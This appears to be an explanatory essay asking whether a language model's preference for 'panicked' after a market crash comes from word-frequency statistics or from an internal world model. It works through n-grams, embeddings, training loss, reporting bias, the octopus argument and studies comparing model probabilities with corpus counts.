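# Word frequencies or a model of the world: why a language model expects panic after a market crash

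## The market-crash sentence and two explanations of the model's choice

A language model is a computer system that takes in the words of a text so far and gives every possible next word a probability. After "The market crashed and investors ___", it gives "panicked" a higher probability than "celebrated". One explanation is that words like "crashed" and "panicked" often appear together in the text developers trained the model on, and the model reproduces that pattern. The other is that the model has some internal record that prices fell and the investors lost money, and it predicts what people in that position usually do.

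It matters in practice which explanation is right, because a system that relies on which words usually appear together will go wrong when the words are ordinary but the situation is not. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point about the wider debate, in which people often want to know whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike those already tried. The market sentence is a worked example, and all its probabilities and prices are invented.

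### What the model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates next-word prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". A hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and spreads the rest over other words. To write text, the model draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Improbable words therefore still appear sometimes. A model that gave "celebrated" a probability of 0.001 after the market sentence would write it about once in a thousand attempts.

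Strictly, the model predicts tokens, i.e. words or parts of words. GPT-4, for instance, handles "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The next-token probability is the probability the model gives to a token as the continuation of the text so far. This matters for the comparison, since "panicked" may be one token in one model and two in another. Suppose a model splits it into "panic" and "ked", with probabilities 0.05 and 0.6 (the second one given that "panic" has already appeared). The whole word then has a probability of

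0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

Reading the probability of "panicked" from its first token alone would give 0.05, which is too high because that figure also includes "investors panic" and other continuations.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, because it turns products into sums. For "panicked", −3.00 and −0.51 add up to −3.51. If "celebrated" is a single token with a probability of 0.001, its log-probability is −6.91. The difference of 3.4 means that "panicked" is 30 times as probable as "celebrated".

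The model "prefers" one word to the other only in the sense that it gives that word a higher probability. A third word, perhaps "lost", may well be more probable than either. *Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar convention for multiple-choice questions, taking the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer.

The probabilities can also differ between a base model and a chat model. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, much of it from the web. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer as an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe three later stages, using instructions with sample responses, pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, and problems with checkable answers. The base model is the simpler case to start with, because its preference for "panicked"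 is a prediction about how a document continues.

### Four accounts, from simple to complex

The crudest explanation is that the model favours whichever word is more common in English. This is hard to check with a raw count, because "celebrated" can also be an adjective meaning "famous", as in "a celebrated pianist" (Dictionary.com, *celebrated*). The adjective cannot fill the blank, but a raw count would include it. Kilgarriff's *BNC database and word frequency lists* describes two ways of counting words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words. One list counts all the forms of a verb together, including "celebrate" and "celebrated". The other counts each form separately by part of speech, which is the count needed here. Kilgarriff also warns that frequencies alone give a very limited picture, because words cluster in some documents and are missing from others.

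If "celebrated" is more common than "panicked", overall word frequency predicts the wrong word after the market sentence. Whichever word is more common, overall frequency ignores context, so it must rank the two words the same way after "The team won the final and the fans". It therefore can't explain why a model would prefer "panicked" after the market sentence and "celebrated" after this one.

Counts of word sequences bring the context in. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from how often such sequences occur in a corpus. With four-word sequences, the estimate for "panicked" is

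count("crashed and investors panicked") ÷ count("crashed and investors").

The prediction depends on the length of the window. A model built on three-word sequences uses only "and investors" as context, so it makes the same prediction whether the market crashed or soared. Four-word sequences include "crashed", and five-word sequences also include "market". A six-word sequence is the entire sentence, which a corpus may contain a few times or never. If the corpus does contain it, the model is recalling the sentence to predict its last word.

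In 1981 Ned Block imagined an extreme case of recall, a machine now known as Blockhead that holds a conversation by looking up answers its builders had prepared for every possible question. Millière and Buckner propose treating the suspicion that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis for evidence to refute. They think the models do more than recall answers and can blend patterns from their training text into new output.

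Another explanation relies on similarity of meaning. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a reader who has never met "difficult" but sees it near mentions of steep hills and decisions, where "hard" also occurs, and can guess that the two words have similar meanings. Neural networks apply this idea through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words as points in a space, with related words close together. A very simple predictor could average the points for the words in the context and pick the candidate nearest to that average. It could handle "The bourse tumbled and shareholders" even if no document had contained those words in that order, because "bourse" is close to "market" and "tumbled" is close to "crashed".

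Such averaging loses the structure of the sentence. As Millière and Buckner point out, it makes "a law book" and "a book law" identical. In an average, "crashed" acts as a cue word that raises the probability of "panicked" whatever the sentence goes on to say about the crash. Current language models can do more than average. They use the transformer design, which weighs the other parts of the text as it processes each token and so can take account of how they relate. A given model may still not use that ability in a given sentence.

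These accounts vary considerably in power, but they are all versions of the frequency explanation, the claim that the model's choice follows from counts of words and word combinations in its training text. This includes the account based on embeddings, because embeddings condense co-occurrence, the appearance of words near each other.

The world-model explanation is the most complex account. It adds a situation representation, which is activity inside the network that encodes who did what, who holds what, and who gains or loses. In the market sentence, it would encode that prices fell and that the investors, who presumably own shares, are worse off. The network would combine this with general knowledge about how people react to losses, and so predict "panicked".

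### The investor who had bet on the fall

The original sentence cannot separate the two explanations, because the cue words and the situation both suggest panic. In the variation "The market crashed and the investor who had bet on the fall ___", the cue words still suggest panic, but the crash is good news for the investor. One can bet on a fall by borrowing a share, selling it at 100, buying it back at 60 after the crash and returning it, which leaves a profit of 40, less costs.

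The second sentence still contains "market" and "crashed", and it adds "fall", so similarity of meaning still favours "panicked", possibly by more than before. A model that counts short word sequences can use little beyond "on the fall". Only a representation of who gained gives a reason to expect "celebrated" to become more likely. Because the same two words compete in both sentences, any general advantage one has from being common cancels out when we compare the gap between them in the first sentence with the gap in the second.

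A rise in the probability of "celebrated" would not settle which explanation is right. Newspapers and books often describe traders who made a fortune in a crash, so the phrase "bet on the fall" may itself have become a cue for triumph. Ruling that out requires a set of matched sentences.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers use "world model" in more than one sense. Samsami and colleagues use it for the knowledge stored in a model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. A world model in this sense would include the knowledge that crashes frighten shareholders, but that knowledge is not yet a representation of the particular investors and crash in the sentence.

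The definition that Li and colleagues propose is narrower and easier to test. It concerns whether the network's internal state contains a simplified copy of the state of the world. In their notation, with the market sentence filled in:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the market example |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the crash and the people it affected |
| α | observation | someone writes about it |
| X | input | the text |
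| f₁ | first part of the network | the layers up to some midpoint |
| Z | internal state | the activity at that midpoint |
| M | the model of the world | "gains" or "loses" |
| φ₁ | map from world to M | a person who knows the facts assigns the label |
| g | map from Z to M | a simple function reads off the label |

The network contains a world model if φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. That is, labelling the event directly gives the same answer as writing it up, running the text through the first layers and reading the label off the activity. Both maps have to be simple, because with a complicated enough g almost anything would count as a world model. In practice g is often a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. Real networks will satisfy the equation only approximately.

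Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the label straight from the input. This condition is hard to meet because co-occurrence counts already contain a rough model of many things, from geography to social structure. In the plain market sentence, a negative weight on "crashed" is enough. Adding up word weights no longer works when some investors have bet on a fall. Consider a crash and a rise, each with an owner of shares and someone who has bet on a fall. The owner in the crash and the bettor in the rise lose, and the other two gain. If a score adds a weight for the market's direction to a weight for the investor's position, the two losers' scores have the same total as the two gainers' scores. Both losers therefore cannot lie below a threshold that both gainers exceed. A linear probe that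 gets all four cases right has found something that no such sum over the words supplies. A network with random weights might supply it by accident, though, so Li and colleagues suggest one as a control.

The "emergent" condition applies the same test to the output. If a simple function of the model's predictions already yields the label, finding the label inside the network is no surprise. In the market example, the activity just before the blank may look like a record of loss or gain but only be preparation for predicting "panicked" or "celebrated". It would be safer to probe at a point in the text where the next word isn't expected to describe a reaction.

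A network may also contain a representation that has no effect on its output. To be "causal", a world model must account for some aspect of the output, which researchers test by deliberately changing the network's internal activity, a method called intervention. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that predicted Amazon reviews character by character. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Finally, a world model may be "local", meaning that it works only for some range of situations, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have only local world models. A language model might, for example, track gains and losses only in financial news.

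These conditions don't require perfect predictions, and perfect predictions would not be enough to meet them. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. The conditions also don't require the network to work out the results of actions. The definition therefore leaves out part of the world-model explanation, the step from "has lost money" to "panics".

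The definition does not address consciousness. Li and colleagues introduce it with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner whose control network encodes its position on a floor plan. One can check whether the network encodes the floor plan without deciding whether the machine is conscious. They would also drop the question of whether a network "understands" its input, because they think it causes confusion. Nor does the model's choice express an opinion. A model that rates "panicked" as more likely has not judged that investors ought to panic or that anyone should sell. Similarly, Jurafsky and Martin observe that a model that often sees "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with male pronouns, which reflects the text it learned from.

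The two explanations can both be partly true. A base model learns by predicting text, so any representation of a situation in it must have come from regularities in text. Under either explanation, then, the model learned from statistics. The explanations differ on whether it learned associations between words or a computation that uses a representation of the situation those words describe. One network may contain both. Li and colleagues mention a network trained on the board game Othello that had an internal model of the board and still relied on brittle rules of thumb.

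Suppose the gap of 3.4 between "panicked" and "celebrated" is the sum of 2.5 from cue words and 0.9 from a situation representation. For the investor who had bet on the fall, the cue words still contribute 2.5, but the situation representation contributes −0.9, so the gap shrinks to 1.6. The model would still prefer "panicked" for someone who had just made a profit, and only the smaller gap would point to the situation representation.

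## What training on next-word prediction implies

Developers train a base model by having it predict the next token of a real text, then adjusting its weights according to how much probability it gave the actual token. The training consists of nothing else. Whether a model trained this way can learn more than facts about words, and so use more than those facts to predict "panicked", depends on which predictions lower its error and on what information the text contains.

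### The loss and where it is lowest

Developers measure the error with the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives it as

L = −Σᵢ p(i) log q(i),

where q(i) is the probability the model gives to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. Every term but one vanishes, which leaves minus the log-probability of the actual token. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the loss is 3.51 if the text goes on with "panicked" and 6.91 if it goes on with "celebrated". An optimisation procedure, gradient descent, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the training text.

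One document on its own would push the probability of its next word towards 1. But different documents continue the same words differently. If P(w|c) is how often the source of the text continues the context c with the word w, the average loss in that context is

−Σ P(w|c) log q(w|c), summed over all words w.

Suppose 90 of 100 documents continue with "panicked" and 10 with "celebrated". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average loss rises to 0.470 because the loss on each "celebrated" is much larger. With 0.5 for each word, it is 0.693.

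No other probabilities do better than 0.9 and 0.1, and the same holds for any number of words. The extra loss from using q instead of P is

Σ P(w|c) log [P(w|c) ÷ q(w|c)],

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1. Applying this to q ÷ P shows that the extra loss is at least Σ (P − q), which is 1 − 1 = 0. It equals 0 only if q and P agree on every word.

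The target of training is therefore statistical. A perfect base model would give "panicked" a probability equal to how often the word follows that context in the source of the text. But the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, so a network that adds up weights for cue words and one that works out who lost money have the same loss if they output the same probabilities.

### Why counting is not enough

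A table of counts would predict the next word accurately if every context occurred thousands of times in the training text, but most contexts longer than a few words never occur there. GPT-2, a 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a table to cover.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) estimates how much text a counting method would need for the related task of telling whether one sentence follows from another. For four-word sentences, about 10¹⁰ sentences would be enough, roughly the amount of text OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as much. The requirement grows this fast because each additional word makes a particular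 sentence rarer by a roughly constant factor.

Estimating the probability of the next word by dividing one count by another gives 0 ÷ 0 for a context that never occurred in the training text. A model with a low loss on new text must therefore generalise from the contexts it was trained on. This rules out a pure lookup table like Blockhead but not the frequency explanation, since predictions based on cue words or embeddings also generalise. Even a three-word n-gram model generalises to some extent. When Merrill and colleagues trained one on artificial text, it was better than a plain table of text frequencies at identifying which sentences followed from each other. Measurements are needed to establish how closely the predictions of large models follow such short-sequence counts.

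Pietsch gives a more ambitious account of this generalising, comparing it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator varies one circumstance and watches whether the outcome changes. Suppose two passages about a crash match closely, except that one investor held shares and the other had bet on a fall, and the passages continue differently. The investor's position then made the difference, rather than, say, the day of the week. Pietsch concludes that a model can infer causal structure from enough varied text, and that this structure will match the world's if developers choose the training text adequately.

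Pietsch explains how training could get beyond memorised sequences, but not whether the model learns a rule about phrases or a representation of the investor's position. Only words vary in a text, so "bet on the fall" could change the model's prediction merely as a cue.

### A prediction as a sum over situations

Text carries information about situations because people usually write with some situation in mind. Merrill and colleagues formalize this by treating the probability of a text as an average over everything its author might believe, weighted by how common those beliefs are among authors. In their example, a legendary Viking hero is more likely to produce the line "We swung our swords" than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker is, but both contribute to its overall probability.

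The same reasoning works for one word. If s stands for a possible situation, the rules of probability give

P(w|c) = Σ P(s|c) P(w|s), summed over all situations s.

P(s|c) is how likely the situation is given the text so far, and P(w|s) is how likely the word is in that situation. The formula holds if s includes everything in the context that matters for the next word.

The example for the market sentence uses two situations and new invented numbers, with 95% of investors holding shares and 5% having bet on the fall.

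| | Holds shares | Bet on the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, given only that the market crashed | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Weight, given a text that makes the bet very likely | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "celebrated" | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "panicked" | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With the weights in the first row,

P("celebrated") = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295
P("panicked") = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1905.

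"Panicked" is about six times as probable as "celebrated". The 5% of investors who bet on the fall account for about two thirds of the probability of "celebrated", so anyone who reads that an investor celebrated should raise the chance that she had bet on the fall from 5% to 68%. That changes what to expect from the rest of the sentence.

If the text instead makes it 98% likely that she bet on the fall, the probability of "celebrated" becomes 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.392, and that of "panicked" becomes 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.014. "Celebrated" is now more likely than "panicked" because the weights of the situations have changed, while the lower half of the table has stayed the same.

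A model could match all four results without computing the sum, by adding 2.59 to the log-probability of "celebrated" and subtracting 2.62 from that of "panicked" whenever the text contains "bet on the fall". This rule would fail for "the investor who had decided not to bet on the fall", but further rules could handle that phrase and other exceptions.

If 100 phrases can indicate an investor's position and 1,000 words can describe a reaction, rules that adjust for each pair separately require 100,000 numbers. Working through two situations requires about 2,100, one for each phrase to set the weights and one for each reaction in each situation. This is a reason to think that training might produce something like the sum, but it isn't proof, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the solution that uses the fewest numbers. Evidence on whether it does has to come from inside the network.

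A low loss also doesn't show that a model handles the unusual investor correctly. Suppose a model ignores the bet and leaves the probability of "celebrated" at 0.0295 when it should be 0.392. Each time the word then appears, the loss is 2.6 higher than necessary. If this happened once in every ten million tokens, the average loss would rise by only 0.00000026, too little to notice. Merrill and colleagues make the same point about rare texts in general. A model can be very close to the source on average and still be far off for sentences that hardly ever occur. Those rare sentences are the ones that would distinguish the two explanations.

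### Why text frequencies differ from the world's

The 95% in the table was a share of investors, but the model's training target reflects a share of texts, and the two can differ widely. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this kind of discrepancy reporting bias. In Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

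They explain the pattern by what people choose to write. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, and they dwell on what interests people, even when it is unsurprising. The proportions also vary by genre, so a financial newspaper and a novel will be biased in different directions. Some knowledge rarely appears in print because everyone has it. One example is that people act to avoid loss, which is more or less what a reader needs to know to understand the market sentence.

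Few investors celebrate a crash, but those who do make a good story. If 950 of 1,000 investors hold shares, 50 have bet on the fall, and journalists write about roughly ten from each group, then about half the investors in the articles have bet on the fall. Putting 0.5 and 0.5 into the sum gives 0.205 for "celebrated" and 0.105 for "panicked". To minimise its loss, a model trained on these articles would have to give "celebrated" a higher probability than "panicked", even though panic is about six times as common as celebration among the 1,000 investors.

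The bias may equally favour panic. *Crash Narratives* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2022) counted references to past crashes in the *Wall Street Journal*. References to the 1929 crash peaked in October 1987, when prices collapsed again, and the newspaper mentioned the 1987 crash more than 2,000 times in the following years. Its headline on the day after the 1987 crash already included the words "Panicky Selling". One crash can thus supply thousands of passages, and more appear whenever prices fall again. Most shareholders may well do nothing in a crash, but newspapers have little reason to report that.

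Both kinds of model learn from the same articles, so we can't use reporting bias to determine which kind we have. But because of that bias, a base model's probability for "panicked" is a poor estimate of how many investors panic. Some of what writers omit can still be inferred. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences that report an unmet expectation, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses often break. By the same logic, "The market crashed, but she didn't panic" is evidence that people expect panic.

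### The octopus argument

All of this assumes that one can learn about situations from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that text alone can teach only so much. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

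Small talk goes well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but it recognises the message as similar to earlier ones about mangos and nails. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to, and A is satisfied. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. The argument behind the story has five steps:

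1. The training text of a language model consists only of form, i.e. observable language such as marks on a page.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller have in mind mainly what a speaker intends to communicate, but also the conventional meaning of an expression, which one can test against the world.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out this relation, however much of it there is.
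4. A system that learns only from form therefore cannot learn meaning.
5. Because people constantly have new things to communicate, the system's replies will eventually diverge from those of someone who does connect words to the world.

In a second example from Bender and Koller, a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, without seeing any inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. They admit that the test is unfair because the training data lack the information it requires, and say that this is their point. They also accept that unit tests, short pieces of code that pair inputs with expected results, would supply some of that information.

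The argument covers systems trained purely to predict text, so it applies more clearly to base models than to chat models, whose later training includes people's judgements of responses. Bender and Koller also accept that such systems learn what they call a reflection of meaning, and a situation representation might be one. An octopus that had followed years of messages about share prices could keep track of who had bet on a fall, and predict a cheerful message after a crash, without knowing what a share is. The further claim that the octopus can only reuse replies to similarly worded messages would undermine the world-model explanation. If that were true, the octopus would answer the investor who had bet on the fall as it answers everyone else who mentions a crash.

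### What the replies establish

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen dispute the claim that text contains too little information. They focus on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "Anna made a profit of 40" entails "Anna made a profit", but not "Anna celebrated". Suppose writers pick sentences at random from everything they believe, and one has just written that Anna made a profit of 40. If that writer believes 20 sentences, the chance of repeating the first sentence is 1 in 20, and so is the chance of writing that she made a profit. The chance of writing that she celebrated is 1 in 20 if the writer believes she did and 0 otherwise, so it is lower on average across writers. In this simple setting, x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x".

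Real authors don't choose at random, so the main theorem assumes that they try to be informative and brief. It states that x entails y exactly when

p(xy) ÷ p(x$) = p(yy) ÷ p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. If x entails y, adding y after x is just as pointless as saying y twice. The theorem shows that probabilities of strings can contain facts about when sentences are true. It requires perfect probabilities, however, including that of the same sentence twice in a row, which hardly ever occurs and so has little effect on the loss. It also relates sentences to other sentences, and someone who defines meaning as a link to the world can accept it without giving up the octopus argument.

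In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs, and tended to work better with models that predicted text better. But on these collections it worked in reverse, because sentences that followed logically from the previous one were more probable than the theory allows, not less. People repeat themselves more than the theory assumes. In six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, whereas writers who avoided all redundancy would produce about 0.001%.

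So the probabilities of these older models contain information about entailment, but the original theory cannot be the reason. The study does not show what produces the effect inside the models. One possible explanation is that sentences that follow from each other often share words. The study made a comparison with a baseline that uses only sentence length, but this does not rule out that explanation.

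In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) consider the narrower question of whether the words in a model's output refer to anything. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happen to trace the same letters in sand say nothing. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano through its history, a chain of use that leads back to the man himself. The words in a model's training text have such a history too, so the text is more than bare form.

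Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. For that, the model would have to belong to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, and perhaps be capable of at least a minimal intention to use words as others do. Even if its words do refer, we would learn little from that about the market sentence. "Investors" in a model's output could refer to real investors even if the network didn't represent who had lost money, just as Luke refers to Peano while being wrong about him.

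In the most recent reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) accept that language models learn from strings of words but deny that this limits the models to representing strings. People learn to speak from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Futrell and Mahowald are responding to linguists who argue, roughly, that language rests on structures that are not visible in strings and that the statistics of strings cannot capture, so language models, as statistical systems trained on strings, cannot model language.

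They also describe a case where the training data alone did not determine which rule networks learned. Earlier networks that learned to turn statements into questions picked up a rule based on word order. When other researchers trained networks on the same data with a different, more realistic objective, the networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

Futrell and Mahowald say that what a given model has learned is an empirical matter. They also focus mainly on grammar, and Bender and Koller had already conceded that a system might learn grammatical structure from form alone. The dispute continues. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, sides with Futrell and Mahowald and quotes Bender and Hanna as maintaining, in 2025, that the models only manipulate form. Even a perfect grasp of grammar would not be enough for the market sentence. A network might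 correctly represent that "who had bet on the fall" describes the investor without representing that she made money.

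## Comparing a model's predictions with counts of its training text

Some developers publish the text they trained their models on, so researchers can test the frequency explanation. They count how often a given word follows a phrase in that text and compare this frequency with the probability the model gives the word after the same phrase.

### Computing an n-gram probability

An n-gram model divides one count by another, which doesn't help if the corpus never contains the sequence. The usual remedy is backoff. The model drops the first word of the context and tries again, and repeats this until it finds a sequence that does occur. In a simple version called Stupid Backoff, each dropped word also multiplies the estimate by 0.4. For a word w after a context c,

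p(w|c) = count(c w) ÷ count(c), if the corpus contains "c w"
p(w|c) = 0.4 × p(w|c without its first word), if it doesn't.

When no context is left, the model uses the word's share of the whole corpus.

With five-word sequences, the context for the blank in the market sentence is "market crashed and investors". Suppose a corpus has this phrase followed by "panicked" but never by "celebrated", and the longest match for "celebrated" is "investors celebrated". The model has then dropped three words, and its estimate for "celebrated" is

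0.4³ × count("investors celebrated") ÷ count("investors").

The estimate for "panicked" comes only from crashes, while the one for "celebrated" comes from any occasion on which investors celebrated, including rallies. Liu, Min and colleagues point out in *Infini-gram* (2024) that this kind of backoff also does not give a proper set of probabilities, because the length of the context depends on the candidate word. Their version shortens the context only until it occurs in the corpus, then uses that context for every candidate. Both estimates then come from the same context, but a word that never follows it in the corpus gets a probability of zero. They call this an ∞-gram model because the context can have any length.

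### Searching trillions of tokens

A table of all five-token sequences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and longer sequences would need far more. The search engine that Liu and colleagues built, also called infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "market crashed and investors" are therefore next to each other in the list, like the words beginning with "inv" in a dictionary. The engine finds the first and last occurrences and works out the count from their positions in the list. It can search by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for 1.4 trillion positions, so a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine covers four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) with about five trillion tokens in total, and anyone can query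 it on the web.

Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram model on documents kept out of its corpus. It gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a model limited to five tokens. The median context it could match was six tokens, about as long as the one in the market sentence. It was good at completing long words, common phrases and names, but not at recalling facts.

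### Counting the continuations of the market sentence

For the market sentence, a researcher could take a base model and its training corpus, such as one of the Pythia models, an open family from 2023, and the Pile. The researcher would then count how often "the market crashed and investors panicked" and "the market crashed and investors celebrated" appear in the corpus. Each n-gram probability is one of these counts divided by the count of "the market crashed and investors", so the ratio of the probabilities is the ratio of the two counts. The invented probabilities used earlier, 0.03 and 0.001, would fit a corpus in which the first sentence is 30 times as common as the second.

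An exact search misses "Markets crashed, and investors panicked", so the count should include variants with different capitals, punctuation and word forms. Many websites may carry the same news report. If the developers left the copies in, the model learned from each of them, which is a reason to count them all. Some matches will be false, such as "the market crashed and investors celebrated for their caution lost everything", in which the investors did not celebrate. Finding these requires reading some of the documents, which infini-gram can retrieve.

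The full sentences may be too rare to compare. One could then count "investors panicked" and "investors celebrated", but these phrases also appear in text that isn't about a crash. One could instead count the documents that contain both "market crashed" and one of the verbs, but this ignores who did what. If an article said that shareholders panicked and someone who had bet on the fall celebrated, it would count once for each verb.

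Even good counts for a single pair of verbs may match the model's predictions by chance, so researchers compare counts and predictions for many words at once.

### How much three simple measures explain

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports this comparison for 1,418 model instances, counting each copy saved during training separately. The instances come from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights), two sizes of GPT-2, and small models that the researchers trained themselves, some of which use alternatives to the transformer design. The comparison uses about 117,000 words from web sentences that were not in the models' training text.

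They predicted the log-probability that a model gives to each word from three measures:

- the frequency of the word
- its probability according to five-word sequences, with Stupid Backoff
- the similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the words before it.

The similarity measure resembles the averaging predictor described earlier, and so it also ignores most of the structure of the sentence. With p₁ for the frequency, p₅ for the five-word probability and s for the similarity, the prediction is

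log q ≈ a + b₁ log p₁ + b₂ log p₅ + b₃ s.

A separate linear regression for each model instance finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that minimize the sum of squared errors. R², the share of the variance that the measures explain, is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

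The three measures explain up to 98% of the variance, but this peak comes early in training, when word frequency has its strongest effect and the five-word probabilities don't yet have any positive effect. A model at that stage has learned mainly which words are common, so it would tend to favour the same verb after a market crash as after a team's victory. Peak R² ranges from 0.86 to 0.98 depending on the model, and Michaelov and colleagues don't say in their text which model reached 0.98.

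Later in training, the effect of word frequency falls and that of the five-word probabilities rises, until both level off. R² drops sharply, and it drops furthest in the largest models. Even in a finished model with billions of parameters, the three measures still explain at least half of the variance, though much less than 98%. During the same phase, the largest models begin to do better than smaller ones on standard tests, and Michaelov and colleagues think these models' predictions probably reflect more complex cues by then.

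Those cues don't have to include a representation of the situation. The study looked only at sequences of up to five words, and longer ones might explain part of the rest. It also used fixed embeddings, which represent "crashed" by the same numbers whether a market or a car crashed, so a better measure of similarity might explain more.

We also can't divide the explained variance neatly among the three measures, because they are correlated. Similarity had a correlation of almost 0.7 with word frequency using one set of embeddings, and about 0.35 using another. Similarity still helped predict the models' probabilities after the regression accounted for the other two measures, as we would expect if "crashed" acts as a cue word for "panicked".

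The results changed little when the researchers took their counts from another corpus instead of the model's own training text. An open corpus may therefore be an acceptable substitute when developers keep the training text secret, at least for averages over many words. For a single rare phrase, the choice of corpus could matter a great deal.

### When co-occurrence explains less as training continues

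In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall in a narrower task. They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that the "book" in a note and the "book" in speech belong together.

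In the test, a note that a child had asked for a new book was followed by the child saying "I love this". A model that had learned the connection should give the spoken "book" a higher probability after this note than after one about a toy. Wu and colleagues measured this gain in log-probability for 100 nouns. They also counted how many 512-token stretches of the training text contained both tokens for a noun, and used the logarithm of this count to predict the noun's gain.

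In transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative to the transformer, R² rose sharply at first and then fell, while the gain kept growing. In LSTMs, an older kind of network, R² kept rising but the gain stayed small. Wu and colleagues conclude that the transformers and Mamba-2 first relied on co-occurrence and later on something richer.

R² may have fallen for another reason. R² depends on whether nouns with more co-occurrences have larger gains, but once a model has seen even the rarer nouns often enough to learn them, more co-occurrences may make no difference. R² would then fall even if the model had learned every connection from co-occurrence. The task is also much simpler than completing the market sentence, because the model only has to connect an object in a note with the word for it.

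### Larger models and human completions

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared the predictions of Pythia models of different sizes with sequence counts and with people's answers. They used 3,085 unfinished English sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often answered "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The five most probable tokens for a model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest". The top five for a model with 2.8 billion parameters instead included "colony" and a token that may be the start of "wasp".

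The researchers ranked possible completions by each model's probabilities and by counts of five-token sequences in Wikipedia. They computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. Agreement with the human answers generally rose with model size, reaching about 0.49 for the best model. The human answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the five-token counts and almost none with word frequency.

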